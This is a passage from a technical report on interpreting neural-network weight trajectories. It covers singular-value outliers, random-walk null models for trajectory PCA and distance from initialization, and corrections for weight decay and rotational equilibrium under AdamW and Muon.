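| σ_W | Outlier in W_t | Outlier in W_t − W_0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | From step 4 | From step 1, always 25% above the bulk edge |
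| 1 | From step 7 | None, since the signal is exactly at the threshold |
| 2 | From step 11 | Never |

In the last case, the layer learns the teacher perfectly and its accumulated update never shows an outlier. Most of the update erases W_0, which is random and has no dominant direction.

In this model, subtracting xW_0 instead of W_0 solves the problem because it leaves (1 − x)W*, which has rank one at every step. One can estimate x by dividing the inner product of W_t and W_0 (the sum of the products of matching entries) by the squared Frobenius norm of W_0. Real training does not shrink all parts of W_0 equally, so the remainder would also contain some of the initial noise.

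### The phase diagram and outliers from large steps

Park and colleagues mapped how the outcome of the first step depends on the learning rate and the initial variance. They borrowed names for the regions from the physics of magnets. For a square matrix with σ_W = 1, the linear model gives these regions:

- **Disordered**, ε below 0.5: no outlier after one step, though one appears later.
- **Ferromagnetic**, ε between 0.5 and 1: an outlier aligned with the teacher after one step, followed by steady convergence.
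- **Paramagnetic**, ε above 1: the weights overshoot the teacher, oscillating toward it if ε is below 2 and diverging if it is above 2.

Larger initial weights narrow the ferromagnetic region because the signal must exceed more noise. They also create a second disordered region at large learning rates, where the step enlarges the bulk enough to cover the signal. Limited data also narrows the range of learning rates that produce an outlier. For a single layer of ReLU neurons, the first two boundaries move from 0.5 and 1 to about 1.3 and 2 (own calculation from their formulas).

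An outlier that appears after a very large step may not last. With ε = 2.5, the squared overlap with the teacher is 0.64 after the first step, zero after the second and below 0.0001 after the 25th (own calculations). For ε between 1 and 2, the formula for W_t implies that the linear model still converges to the teacher, and the aligned outlier remains.

Real networks can do worse in that range. Park and colleagues trained a network with 256 hidden ReLU neurons to predict age from about 20,000 photographs of faces, using SGD for 300 epochs. They varied the learning rate and initial variance, and compared the leading input directions of the first layer between runs with different random starts. For the top k directions they averaged the squared overlap between runs, which would be k/D for random directions in D dimensions. Three kinds of result are relevant here:

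| Training | Agreement between runs | Leading input directions |
|---|---|---|
| Learning signal too weak relative to the initial weights | No better than random | Noise |
| Well-chosen settings, with low test error | High over a range of k | Facial features that differ from the principal components |
| Large steps that still converged, to a poor solution | Mostly in the first direction | Close to the principal components of the images |

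The principal components are the directions in which the images vary most, regardless of the person's age. The outliers in the third case were therefore real and reproducible but had little to do with the task.

Park and colleagues explain this by supposing that large steps make the error signal fluctuate so much that it no longer depends consistently on the input. Each update ΔW is still the product of an error vector and an input vector x. If the errors are random, the output directions average out, but the input directions do not. The expected value of ΔWᵀΔW is then proportional to the average of xxᵀ over the data. Random updates therefore accumulate most along the directions in which the inputs are largest.

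Noise that is stronger along some input directions breaks the Marchenko-Pastur assumption that all entries have independent noise of equal size. Suppose that a 1,024-by-1,024 update is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 per entry, except along one input direction with nine times the variance. The largest singular value is then about 0.010, well above the bulk edge of 0.0064. The leading input direction has a squared overlap of about 0.88 with the high-variance direction. Two independent runs would have leading input directions with a squared overlap of about 0.77 (own calculations), so agreement between runs does not prove learning. Unequal noise of this kind is especially likely in layers that follow a ReLU, because their inputs are never negative and so share a large average component.

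### Examining both matrices

For each layer, one can compute the singular values of both W_t and W_t − W_0 and compare each set with its own bulk edge. The four possible results suggest different explanations:

| Outlier in W_t − W_0 | Outlier in W_t | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The change is concentrated but still weak compared with the initial weights, as after a small first step |
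| No | Yes | The initial weights have shrunk and uncovered a signal, while their removal dominates the update |
| Yes | Yes | One direction is strong by both standards |
| No | No | The change has no dominant direction, or its signal is below both thresholds |

These explanations assume that W_0 is random. A fine-tuned model starts from trained weights that may already have outliers, so it needs a different baseline. Steps in a long run are also not independent, so a null model of the whole trajectory is a safer comparison than a bulk edge that assumes independence.

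None of the four results shows that an outlier is related to the task, so the next step is to test its alignment. In the first layer, one can compare the leading input direction between runs, as Park and colleagues did. This fails in hidden layers, because two runs can learn the same features but assign them to different neurons. Instead, one can project the layer's input activations onto the leading input direction, which gives one number per example. If both runs use the same examples, these numbers are comparable up to an arbitrary sign. One should measure their correlation with the labels on held-out examples, because a direction that only fits chance patterns in the training labels will also correlate with those labels.

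Another check is to compare the leading input direction with the principal components of the layer's input activations, computed without subtracting the mean. If they differ, uneven noise is unlikely to explain the outlier. If they match, the outlier may be noise, but the direction in which the inputs vary most can also be the one that matters for the task, as it was in Bhandarkar and Hanin's model when the learned features helped most.

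## Building null models for weights that move by noise alone

The steps of a training run are not independent, so a null model simulates a whole run in which the weights move but the network learns nothing. One then takes the same measurement on the simulated run and the real one. Even the simplest null model, a random walk, produces patterns that look like structure.

### A random walk under trajectory PCA

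Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived what trajectory PCA gives for a random walk in a very large number of dimensions. Each step adds a new random vector ξ to the position x:

x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t

The argument goes as follows:

1. In high dimensions, independent random vectors are almost perpendicular. If every step has length 1, the inner product of two different steps is therefore close to 0.
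2. The positions at steps s and t share all the steps up to the earlier of the two, so their inner product is the smaller of s and t.
3. PCA needs only these inner products, after subtracting the average position. For a walk of n steps, the eigenvectors are cosines in time, and eigenvalue k is 1/(2(1 − cos(πk/n))). For small k this is about n²/(π²k²).
4. The numbers 1/k² add up to π²/6, so component k explains a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

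The first component therefore explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first six components together reach 90% (own calculation) and the first 66 reach 99%, however many dimensions the walk has.

The position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n)/k. The walk moves smoothly from one extreme to the other along the first component, and goes out and comes back once along the second. Plotting two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by two oscillations at right angles. For the first two components this is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely. The curves still appear when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, as long as it covers many more directions than there are steps.

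A smooth path with a clear turning point is not evidence that training changed course, and a correlation between the first principal component and the loss is weak evidence. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) found such a correlation when it applied PCA to the outputs of transformers during training, and it interprets the first component as "development time". It also notes that pure Brownian motion gives a first component shaped like half a cosine wave. Such a component moves in only one direction, so it correlates with any loss that falls steadily.

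### Trained networks can resemble random walks

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared the theory with a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps and with ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. They recorded the weights at every step for short periods at the start, middle and end of training, and at wider intervals over the whole run. For ResNet-50, they projected the weights onto 30,000 random directions to make PCA feasible.

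The linear classifier moved more directly than a random walk at the start. By the middle of training, its variance was spread more evenly over the components, apart from the first, as in a random walk held near one point by a steady pull. ResNet-50 closely matched a free random walk except in its first component, which explained more of the variance than it would in a free walk, especially near the end. A random walk with constant drift shows the same pattern because the first component captures the drift and the others look like those of a walk without it.

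ResNet-50 reached 71% validation accuracy, so a network can learn a great deal while its trajectory looks mostly random. *The purposeful drunkard*, a blog post on over-interpreting such patterns, calls the random walk the "null hypothesis" for any time series with memory and says that seeing one means the system is not learning. The ResNet-50 result contradicts the second claim. PCA ranks directions by how far the network moves along them, but a small movement can change the network's output more than a large one.

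### Independent steps have a flat spectrum

In the step-window spectrum of the same walk, the singular values are almost equal, because the rows are the steps themselves, which are nearly perpendicular and similar in length. For ten independent steps of a 128-by-128 matrix, the largest singular value should exceed the smallest by only about 5% (own calculation). The 61% in trajectory PCA comes entirely from summing the steps.

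Momentum changes this because each step repeats part of the previous one. Suppose each step keeps 90% of the last step and adds fresh noise. In a window of ten consecutive steps, the first component accounts for about 73% of the sum of squared singular values, and the first singular value is about 2.3 times the second (own calculations). If the window contains changes between checkpoints 100 steps apart, the effect almost disappears, because a step influences later ones for only about ten steps.

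The singular value ratios of 1.40 and 2.83 in Xu's grokking experiments are both well above the value of nearly 1 that independent, evenly spread noise would give. Trajectory PCA and the step window therefore need separate null values, even when they use the same checkpoints.

### How quickly noise increases the distance

How the distance from initialization grows also depends on the process that moves the weights. The table compares the distance at step 10,000 with the distance at step 100 (own calculations).

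| Process | Distance after t steps | Growth from step 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant drift | Proportional to t | 100 times |
| Free random walk | Proportional to √t | 10 times |
| Walk with a pull of 0.1% per step toward its start | √t at first, then constant | 2.3 times |
| Walk on a random loss landscape | Proportional to log t | 2 times |

Distance grows as the square root of the number of steps because the steps are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. A pull toward the starting point eventually balances the noise. With a pull of 0.1% of the current distance per step, this happens after about 500 steps, at a distance of about 22 step lengths. In high dimensions, the walk then stays near this distance and almost never returns to the starting point.

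Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, found that the distance from initialization grew logarithmically in a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, during the first phase of training at a high learning rate. They explained this with a model in which the loss surface is random and differences in loss grow in proportion to distance. To travel a distance d, the weights must cross barriers of height about d. Crossing them by noise alone takes a time of about e^d, so the distance grows as log t. As a check, they moved the initial weights in 1,000 random directions and found that the typical change in loss did grow in proportion to distance.

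However, logarithmic growth does not prove that noise is responsible. Hoffer and colleagues point to later work on logistic regression with linearly separable classes, where the gradient fades as the fit improves, so the weights also grow as log t, along one fixed direction. The walk with a pull is also hard to rule out, because its growth in the table is so close to logarithmic growth that one needs the whole curve to distinguish them.

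Later experiments found that no single law holds throughout training. Chen, Qu and Gong (2021), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, measured how far the weights moved over a lag of τ steps, starting from different points in training. The squared distance grew as τ^a, where a is 1 for a free random walk and 2 for motion in a straight line. In a ResNet-14 trained on CIFAR-10, the exponent was above 1 at longer lags early in training and fell to 0.78 after about 21,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the exponent was 2 early in training.

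Chen and colleagues attribute the fast early movement to occasional large jumps, and found that the gradients were heavy-tailed. A small constant drift could also raise the exponent. Hoffer and colleagues report that the average step is typically orders of magnitude smaller than its random variation. If the average step is 1% as large as that variation, drift and noise contribute equally to the squared distance after 10,000 steps, and the exponent at that point is 1.5 (own calculation). An exponent above 1 is therefore evidence against a free walk, but it does not show which kind of movement occurred instead.

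### Batch noise also makes learned weights grow

Experiments in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* (Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart, 2023) suggest that we cannot subtract the distance due to noise and attribute the rest to learning, because noise also makes the useful weights grow.

They trained fully connected and convolutional networks to sort images into two groups. Their loss function reaches exactly zero once the network classifies every training image with a fixed margin, so each run has a definite end. They measured noise by the temperature T, the learning rate divided by the batch size, and varied the number of training examples P. The final relative distance from initialization followed

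RD ∝ T^δ · P^γ

The next table converts their exponents into the effect of doubling T or P (own calculations). The exponents are uncertain by about 0.2.

| Regime | Distance when T doubles | Distance when P doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 1.7 to 2 times | 1.2 to 1.5 times |
| Feature learning, above a critical temperature | 1.4 to 1.5 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

In the feature-learning regime, noise had no effect on the distance from initialization below the critical temperature. That temperature falls as the training set grows, so noise can affect a run on a large training set even if it made no difference in a pilot on a small one.

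Sclocchi and colleagues explain the growth with a linear classifier whose labels depend only on the sign of the first input. The weights on all the other inputs are useless, and batch noise enlarges them in proportion to T. These larger weights cause the classifier to misclassify training examples near the boundary, where the first input is close to zero. The useful weight must grow to correct these errors, and it must grow further with more training data because some examples then fall closer to the boundary. In this model, noise therefore increases how far learning moves the useful weight, so a simulation of the noise alone underestimates how much of the distance is due to noise.

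The extra movement can take a network out of the lazy regime, but this does not always help. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 in the lazy regime, test error first rose with temperature and fell only at higher temperatures, when the training set was large enough. Distance alone can therefore misrank how well runs with different learning rates or batch sizes have learned.

### Noise pushes singular values apart

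Noise also creates gaps between singular values that would otherwise be equal. Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, describe this with a theory that the physicist Freeman Dyson developed for random matrices. If x_i is the square of the i-th singular value of W, a training step changes it by approximately

x_i ← x_i + ηK_i + (η²/B) Σ g_i²/(x_i − x_j) + (η/√B)·√2·g_i·z_i

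where η is the learning rate, B the batch size and z_i a standard Gaussian random number. K_i is the effect of the average gradient, and g_i measures the noise in the gradient. The sum runs over all the other squared singular values x_j. It grows as two of them approach each other and pushes them apart.

If a symmetric 2-by-2 matrix has a and c on the diagonal and b in the other two places, its eigenvalues differ by √((a − c)² + 4b²). They are equal only when a = c and b = 0, and random noise almost never satisfies both conditions at once.

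Near a minimum, the noise balances the pull of the gradient. The variance of each x_i is then proportional to η/B, so the typical gap between two values with the same target is proportional to √(η/B). Aarts and colleagues confirmed this in a small restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that learns a probability distribution. They trained 7,500 copies at each setting, with learning rates η from 0.01 to 0.1 and batch sizes B from 4 to 64.

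This makes the learning-rate schedule a confound. If the learning rate is cut to a tenth and the batch size stays the same, a gap due to noise should shrink to about 32% of its size once the weights settle (own calculation). If the gap between the leading singular values changes just after the schedule does, the change may therefore have nothing to do with features.

The rule is less reliable for transformers trained with AdamW, which adapts its step size to each weight. In *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-style model with about 210,000 parameters and examined the key matrices of its attention heads, without subtracting the initial weights. After training, the spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues still followed the random-matrix prediction, even though 15–25% of the spectrum had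 moved into a tail beyond the random bulk.

### Six null models, from weak to strong

Each null model below tests another explanation for a pattern in the weights. The first four are simulations, and the last two require new training runs.

| Null model | How to build it | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Free walk | Take each layer's measured step lengths, shuffle them and give each step a random direction | The pattern comes from adding up steps |
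| Walk with momentum | Feed random gradients into the run's own optimizer, with weight decay off | The optimizer's averaging makes the path smooth |
| Walk with weight decay | Do the same from the real W_0, with the real decay and schedule | The initial weights are shrinking |
| Walk with matched covariance | Replace the random gradients with real batch noise, layer by layer | The noise is stronger in some directions |
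| Shuffled labels | Retrain from the same W_0 after permuting the training labels | The network is memorizing its examples |
| Different batch orders | Repeat the run from the same W_0, changing only the order of the data | One particular sequence of batches set the direction |

Step lengths matter because a few large steps can dominate a trajectory. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a paper on token compression in language models, used a free walk with shuffled step lengths as a baseline to test whether its optimization paths were unusually low-dimensional. For a model with 135 million parameters, 99% of the variance took 13.1 components on average, compared with 14.7 for the walk. The small difference means most of the apparent simplicity came from adding up steps. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B, the path needed 82.8 components and the walk 51.3, so the path was more complex than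 the null.

Shuffling the steps also removes the effect of the learning-rate schedule, because it changes their order. A null model meant to test that effect should keep the step lengths in their original order. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a random walk with exponentially shrinking steps looked much like the full training paths of both their models.

Momentum has little effect on trajectory PCA unless its memory covers a substantial part of the run. For a walk of 1,000 steps, their formula puts about 62% of the variance in the first component with a momentum of 0.9 and 76% with 0.99 (own calculations).

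Matching the covariance is harder because a large layer's covariance matrix is too big to store. One can instead draw two random batches at a saved checkpoint, subtract one gradient from the other and divide by √2. The average gradient cancels, and the result has the same covariance as the noise in one batch. Feeding a new difference into the optimizer at each simulated step gives a walk with realistic noise. The checkpoint should come from the same part of training as the simulated step, because the noise changes as the weights move. This null accounts for the uneven input noise that can produce false outliers, as in the face-photograph experiment of Park and colleagues.

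Training on **shuffled labels** shows how much of a pattern memorization can produce, though it is not strictly a null model because the network still learns to fit its training set. Shuffled labels are usually harder to fit than true labels, and networks move further from initialization when fitting takes longer. The true-label and shuffled-label runs are therefore best compared both at the same step and at the same training loss.

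**Runs with different batch orders** need the same initial weights for their directions of movement to be comparable. In *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026), Xu trained small attention-only transformers on modular addition from 20 random starts. Three or four components usually explained 90% of a matrix's movement, compared with six for an unconstrained random walk. But the directions of these components differed between starts, so comparing them across initializations would miss agreement between runs. Starting the runs from the same checkpoint just before a jump takes even less compute. If they then move in the same direction, something other than batch noise set it, though that could be memorization, weight decay or new features.

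### Grokking runs compared with a walk that has weight decay

Xu's later experiments on grokking show why the choice of null matters. Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 parameters, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, and saved the 128-by-128 attention matrices every 100 steps. The networks grokked four arithmetic operations, after about 1,900 to 3,400 steps on average. Xu reports that the first component's share in these runs was 68–83%, which was 5 to 20 standard deviations above that of a random walk.

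A free walk already gives 61%, so the excess is only 7 to 22 percentage points. It is still many standard deviations because a free walk in thousands of dimensions gives almost the same share every time.

Xu's paper does not specify the lengths or directions of the random walk's steps, or whether the walk included momentum or weight decay. For a free walk in all 16,384 dimensions of one matrix, with equal steps, the first component's share varies by only about 0.3 percentage points between simulations. Shares of 68–83% would then be roughly 25 to 75 standard deviations above the null (own calculations). The reported scores are lower, so Xu's null must have had more variation or a higher average, as it might with unequal step lengths.

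Momentum cannot explain the excess. At Xu's setting of 0.9, it raises the null by less than one percentage point over 3,000 steps. Weight decay is a more serious possibility. If the gradients are pure noise, then

W_t = (1 − ηλ)^t · W_0 + accumulated noise

where λ is the weight decay. The first term moves in a straight line from W_0 toward zero. After 3,000 steps at Xu's settings, only 5% of the initial weights remain. The result depends on how large W_0 is compared with the norm at which noise and decay balance. The next table gives the first component's share over 3,000 steps of this null (own calculations).

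| Initial norm divided by balanced norm | First component |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 83% |

Weight decay can therefore put the null below 61% when the initial weights are small, because it limits the walk and spreads its variance over more components. If the initial weights are large, their straight-line shrinkage toward zero dominates and can put the null above 61%.

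With noisy gradients, AdamW moves each weight by about η per step in a random direction. At Xu's settings, noise and decay balance when each attention matrix has a norm of about 2.9. The initial norm is 11.3 if the entries start with variance 1/128, and 8 if they start with half that. In the null model, the first component explains about 76% of the variance in the first case and 64% in the second (own calculations). A network that learned nothing could therefore produce values in much of the range Xu reports.

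However, shrinkage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Xu's runs without weight decay also had a moderately high first component, although their initial weights did not shrink. Xu trained other networks with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a weight decay of 0.1, and these took about 570,000 steps to grok. The same null predicts a higher share for these networks than for the faster runs, about 76–86% (own calculation), but Xu measured a lower one. The real gradients must have contributed movement that this null lacks.

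A more direct test is to compare the first component with W_0. In the simulated null, the absolute cosine between the two is about 0.9, compared with typically 0.008 for a random direction in 16,384 dimensions. One can also remove each checkpoint's projection onto W_0 and repeat the PCA. The null's first component then explains only about 36% of the variance (own calculations). If the first component from the real training run stays far above that, neither shrinkage nor evenly spread noise explains it.

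The same precaution applies when comparing runs with different batch orders. Under this null, the accumulated updates of two runs from the same W_0 have a cosine of about 0.88 to 0.93 after 3,000 steps (own calculation). Their noise is independent, but the updates agree because both runs erase the same initial weights. Removing the part along W_0 from both updates brings the cosine close to zero, so any agreement that remains in real runs needs another explanation.

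## Correcting for weight decay and the steady rotation of weights

Weight decay shrinks W_0 and also determines the norm the weights reach and how fast gradient noise rotates them. Distance from initialization can therefore grow, level off or jump while the network learns nothing. We can predict much of this movement from the optimizer's settings.

### Why only the direction of normalized weights matters

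Most modern networks contain normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. Batch normalization, for example, subtracts the batch mean from a neuron's summed input w · x and divides the result by the batch standard deviation. Doubling w doubles the input, the mean and the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. The loss is then **scale-invariant** in w, meaning it depends on the direction of w but not its length.

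This has two consequences for the gradient:

- It is perpendicular to w, because moving along w does not change the loss.
- Its size is inversely proportional to the length of w. If w is twice as long, the same small step turns it half as far and changes the loss half as much.

Weight decay therefore does not directly change what such a neuron computes. It shortens w, so the next gradient step turns w through a larger angle.

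Batch normalization makes each neuron's weight vector scale-invariant. Layer normalization rescales all the neurons' outputs for one example together, so typically only the weight matrix as a whole is scale-invariant. Angles are most meaningful when measured over the group of weights that is scale-invariant.

### Rotational equilibrium under AdamW

Gradient steps lengthen the weights and weight decay shortens them, so the norm eventually settles. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, worked out this steady state for several optimizers. For AdamW, take a group of C weights and suppose that the gradients are pure noise:

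1. AdamW divides each gradient entry by its typical size, so one gradient eventually moves each weight by about η. The momentum setting β₁, usually 0.9, spreads this movement over several steps without changing its total. Over C weights, the total has length η√C.
2. Noise is perpendicular to the weights on average, and decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared norm changes as r² ← (1 − ηλ)²r² + η²C.
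3. The norm stops changing when the growth equals the shrinkage. Leaving out the tiny (ηλ)² term, this happens at r = √(ηC/(2λ)).
4. A single step is shorter than η√C, because momentum averages recent gradients that partly cancel. Its length is η√C · √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)). Dividing by r gives the rotation per step, in radians:

√(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁))

With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, the weights turn by about 0.19 degrees per step. A 1,024-by-1,024 layer settles at a norm of 72, compared with 32 at the usual Gaussian initialization (own calculations).

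Neither formula depends on the size of the gradient. The rotation doesn't depend on C either, so layers of every size rotate at the same rate. This holds only when decay is separate from the gradient, as in AdamW. In plain Adam with an L2 penalty, the decay is also divided by √v, so the gradient's size matters again. Kosson and colleagues found that the layers of a ResNet-18 trained this way rotated at rates that differed about 30-fold.

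### How well the prediction fits real training

The predicted rotation was accurate in practice, even though no network that learns has purely random gradients. Kosson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet using SGD with momentum, and a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on web text using AdamW. They held the learning rate constant and modified GPT-2 to make its neurons scale-invariant. In both networks, the rotation of every scale-invariant layer settled close to the predicted value. In an unmodified GPT-2, most layers came reasonably close, but some deviated.

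This is probably because batch noise outweighs the average gradient in a single step, unless the batches are very large. So, as with the earlier random-walk comparison, a match with the formula is not evidence that learning has stopped.

### Distance saturates with nothing learned

The same model predicts the distance from initialization (the derivation is this report's own). Suppose the weights start at the equilibrium norm r, and let a = 1 − ηλ. As in the null model with weight decay, W_t is a^t · W_0 plus the gradient steps since the start, each shrunk by the decay applied after it. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split for networks that learn.

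If the steps are noise, the second part is perpendicular to W_0. The total norm stays at r, so the second part has squared norm r²(1 − a^(2t)). The squared relative distance is then

(1 − a^t)² + (1 − a^(2t)) = 2(1 − a^t)

The next table shows the result for η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1 (own calculations).

| Steps | Share of W_0 left | Relative distance | Angle from W_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 0.14 | 8° |
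| 1,000 | 90% | 0.44 | 25° |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1.12 | 68° |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 1.41 | 90° |

The distance levels off at √2, which is the distance between two unrelated vectors of the same length. The weights may still be turning by 0.19 degrees per step at that point, so a plateau in distance need not mean that training has converged.

If the norm of W_0 is k times the equilibrium norm, the limit is √(1 + 1/k²) instead. For the 1,024-by-1,024 layer, the limit is about 2.5 with λ = 0.1 and 1.2 with λ = 1 (own calculations). Two runs that differ only in the decay coefficient can therefore reach very different distances.

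Weight decay acts ten times faster in Xu's faster grokking runs, which use η = 0.001 and λ = 1. By the time those networks typically grokked, decay alone would have left only 3–15% of the initial weights (own calculations).

### Schedule changes that look like transitions

The equilibrium norm is proportional to √(η/λ), so it changes when the learning rate η or the decay coefficient λ changes. The weights then move toward the new equilibrium, which can look like a transition in training.

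The next table shows this for pure noise. The weights start at the equilibrium norm for η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, and by step 1,000 they have moved a relative distance of 0.44. One setting then changes, and the rows give the state at step 2,000 (own calculations).

| Change at step 1,000 | Relative distance | Norm relative to W_0 | Angle from W_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.00 | 35° |
| Learning rate × 10 | 3.02 | 2.96 | 84° |
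| Learning rate ÷ 10 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 25° |
| Weight decay × 10 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 45° |

Raising the learning rate increases the distance from initialization sevenfold within 1,000 steps. Lowering it stops the distance from changing, which is easy to mistake for convergence. Stronger weight decay makes the distance grow faster while the norm of the weights shrinks.

A linear warmup has a similar effect. While the learning rate rises steadily from zero, the distance due to noise grows as t^1.5, compared with √t at a constant learning rate. Doubling the number of steps then multiplies the distance by 2.8 instead of 1.4 (own calculation, ignoring weight decay). The distance curve bends upward during warmup, as it might if the network were starting to learn features.

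The norm also lags behind its target, so the rate of turning no longer follows the nominal schedule. The gap in squared norm shrinks by 63% in about 1/(2ηλ) steps. This is 5,000 steps for a learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 0.1, but 50,000 once η falls to a tenth of that value. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) describes the effect under a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave. The effective learning rate drops early as the norm grows, then falls roughly as the square root of the schedule.

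The end of a long run has its own false alarm. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a language model with 120 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, using AdamW and a cosine schedule. Late in training, the weight norm fell rapidly and the gradient norm more than doubled. Defazio's explanation starts from SGD, where the same balance between decay and gradient steps gives

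gradient norm / weight norm = √(2λ/η)

As η approaches zero, the target ratio rises without limit. It is ten times higher when the learning rate has fallen to 1% of its peak, although the actual ratio doesn't rise as fast. AdamW approximately follows the same rule, with differently weighted norms. A run of 10 billion tokens was too short to show the effect, so a short pilot may not show it either.

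Defazio's correction, AdamC, multiplies the weight decay of normalized layers by the ratio of the current learning rate to the maximum learning rate. This keeps the target constant, and in the experiment it made the weight norm much more stable and removed most of the rise in the gradient. In a ResNet-50, the corresponding change to SGD removed the sharp rise at the end of training but left a slow upward trend, which must have another cause. AdamC also lowered the loss, so it changes training as well as the measurements.

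AdamC also changes when the weights reach equilibrium. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), convergence under AdamC depends on the sum of the squared learning rates, so warmup and the tail of a cosine schedule contribute little. A linear warmup contributes a third as much as the same number of steps at the full learning rate (own calculation).

In two runs with the same ηλ (learning rate times weight decay), the weights eventually rotate at the same rate, but they rotate more slowly at first in the run with the lower learning rate and stronger decay. Kosson and colleagues (2025) compared two such runs of a LLaMA-style language model, with learning rates that differed 16-fold. The size of the updates relative to the weights also differed 16-fold at the start, then gradually converged.

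Under pure noise, changing η and λ while keeping their product fixed greatly changes the distance from initialization. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the 1,024-by-1,024 layer moves a relative distance of 0.97 in its first 1,000 steps. With a sixteenth of the learning rate and 16 times the decay, it moves 0.11. After 30,000 steps, the distances are 2.45 and 0.96 (own calculations). This matters for comparisons across widths because μP lowers AdamW's learning rate for wider hidden layers, and many people raise λ to compensate.

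### The same equilibrium under Muon

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, extended the theory to Muon. They found that the optimizer matters only through two numbers: the norm U of its update (before multiplication by η) and the sum S of the correlations between an update and each earlier one. When ηλ is small, their formulas reduce to

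equilibrium norm ≈ U · √(η(1 + 2S)/(2λ))

rotation per step ≈ √(2ηλ/(1 + 2S))

For AdamW, S is about β₁/(1 − β₁), or 9 at the usual β₁ of 0.9, which recovers the earlier results. The singular values of Muon's updates are all equal, so for a square matrix U is the square root of the width. Muon's S is no larger than AdamW's at the same β₁, so its weights rotate at least as fast.

With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and no momentum, a 1,024-by-1,024 layer would settle at a norm of 72 under AdamW and 2.3 under Muon, but would turn by 0.81 degrees per step under both (own calculations). Some versions of Muon multiply the update by a constant to bring its size closer to that of Adam's, which raises U and the equilibrium norm but leaves the rotation unchanged.

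The derivation assumes scale invariance and Gaussian noise of equal strength in every entry. Real transformers satisfy neither condition exactly, but the main prediction about norms held in a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW. The norms of the query, key and value matrices rose during warmup and fell as the learning rate decayed, while the gradients of these matrices grew late in training.

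### Corrections, in order

**Report angle and norm separately.** If q is ‖W_t‖/‖W_0‖ and φ is the angle between W_t and W_0, then

RD² = 1 + q² − 2q·cos φ

Different movements of the weights can produce the same distance from initialization. Doubling the norm without changing direction gives a relative distance of 1, and so does rotating the weights by 60 degrees at constant norm. In a scale-invariant layer, only the rotation changes the function.

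Wen and colleagues show how little the norm can matter. They trained two language models with AdamW, one with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and the other with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The product ηλ was the same, and the training loss curves nearly overlapped. Yet the query and key matrices they plotted had norms about twice as large in the second model, as expected from the √(η/λ) scaling.

Over a long run, the angle between the current weights and the initial weights W_0 approaches 90 degrees and then stops being informative, but the angle between successive checkpoints remains useful throughout training.

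**Subtracting the decay.** The simpler of two methods multiplies together the factors 1 − ηλ for all steps so far, using the learning rate logged at each step, and subtracts that fraction of W_0 from W_t. The remainder contains only gradient steps, though later decay has shrunk the older ones. This method needs only the two checkpoints and the schedule. Unlike estimating the fraction from the inner product of W_t and W_0, it keeps any change the gradients made along W_0.

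The second way adds back all the decay that has occurred, giving the plain sum of the gradient steps:

W_t − W_0 + Σ η_s·λ·W_s

The sum covers all steps before t, so one should accumulate it during training or approximate it from closely spaced checkpoints. Under pure noise, the result grows as √t, so it can be compared with a random walk without decay. Splitting the direction of recent updates in the same way helps interpret grokking runs. Neither subtraction removes noise or the indirect effect of decay on later gradients.

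**Compare the rotation with its predicted value.** Most people save checkpoints too rarely to measure rotation per step. Over n steps at equilibrium, noise alone should give

cos(angle between checkpoints) = (1 − ηλ)^n

provided that n is much larger than the 10 or so steps that momentum spans (own derivation). For checkpoints 100 steps apart, this is about 8 degrees when ηλ = 0.0001 and 25 degrees when ηλ = 0.001. The formula is the same for AdamW and Muon, because differences in momentum average out. For PyTorch's SGD with momentum α, replace ηλ with ηλ/(1 − α).

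Long intervals also make a weak signal easier to see. Suppose 5% of the length of each gradient's contribution always points in the same direction, perpendicular to W_0. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, each step would be only about 2% longer than a step of pure noise. But after 1,000 steps, the angle from W_0 would be 41 degrees instead of 25, and the relative distance would be 0.80 instead of 0.44 (own calculations). Only the excess over the prediction needs explaining, and it may still come from memorization.

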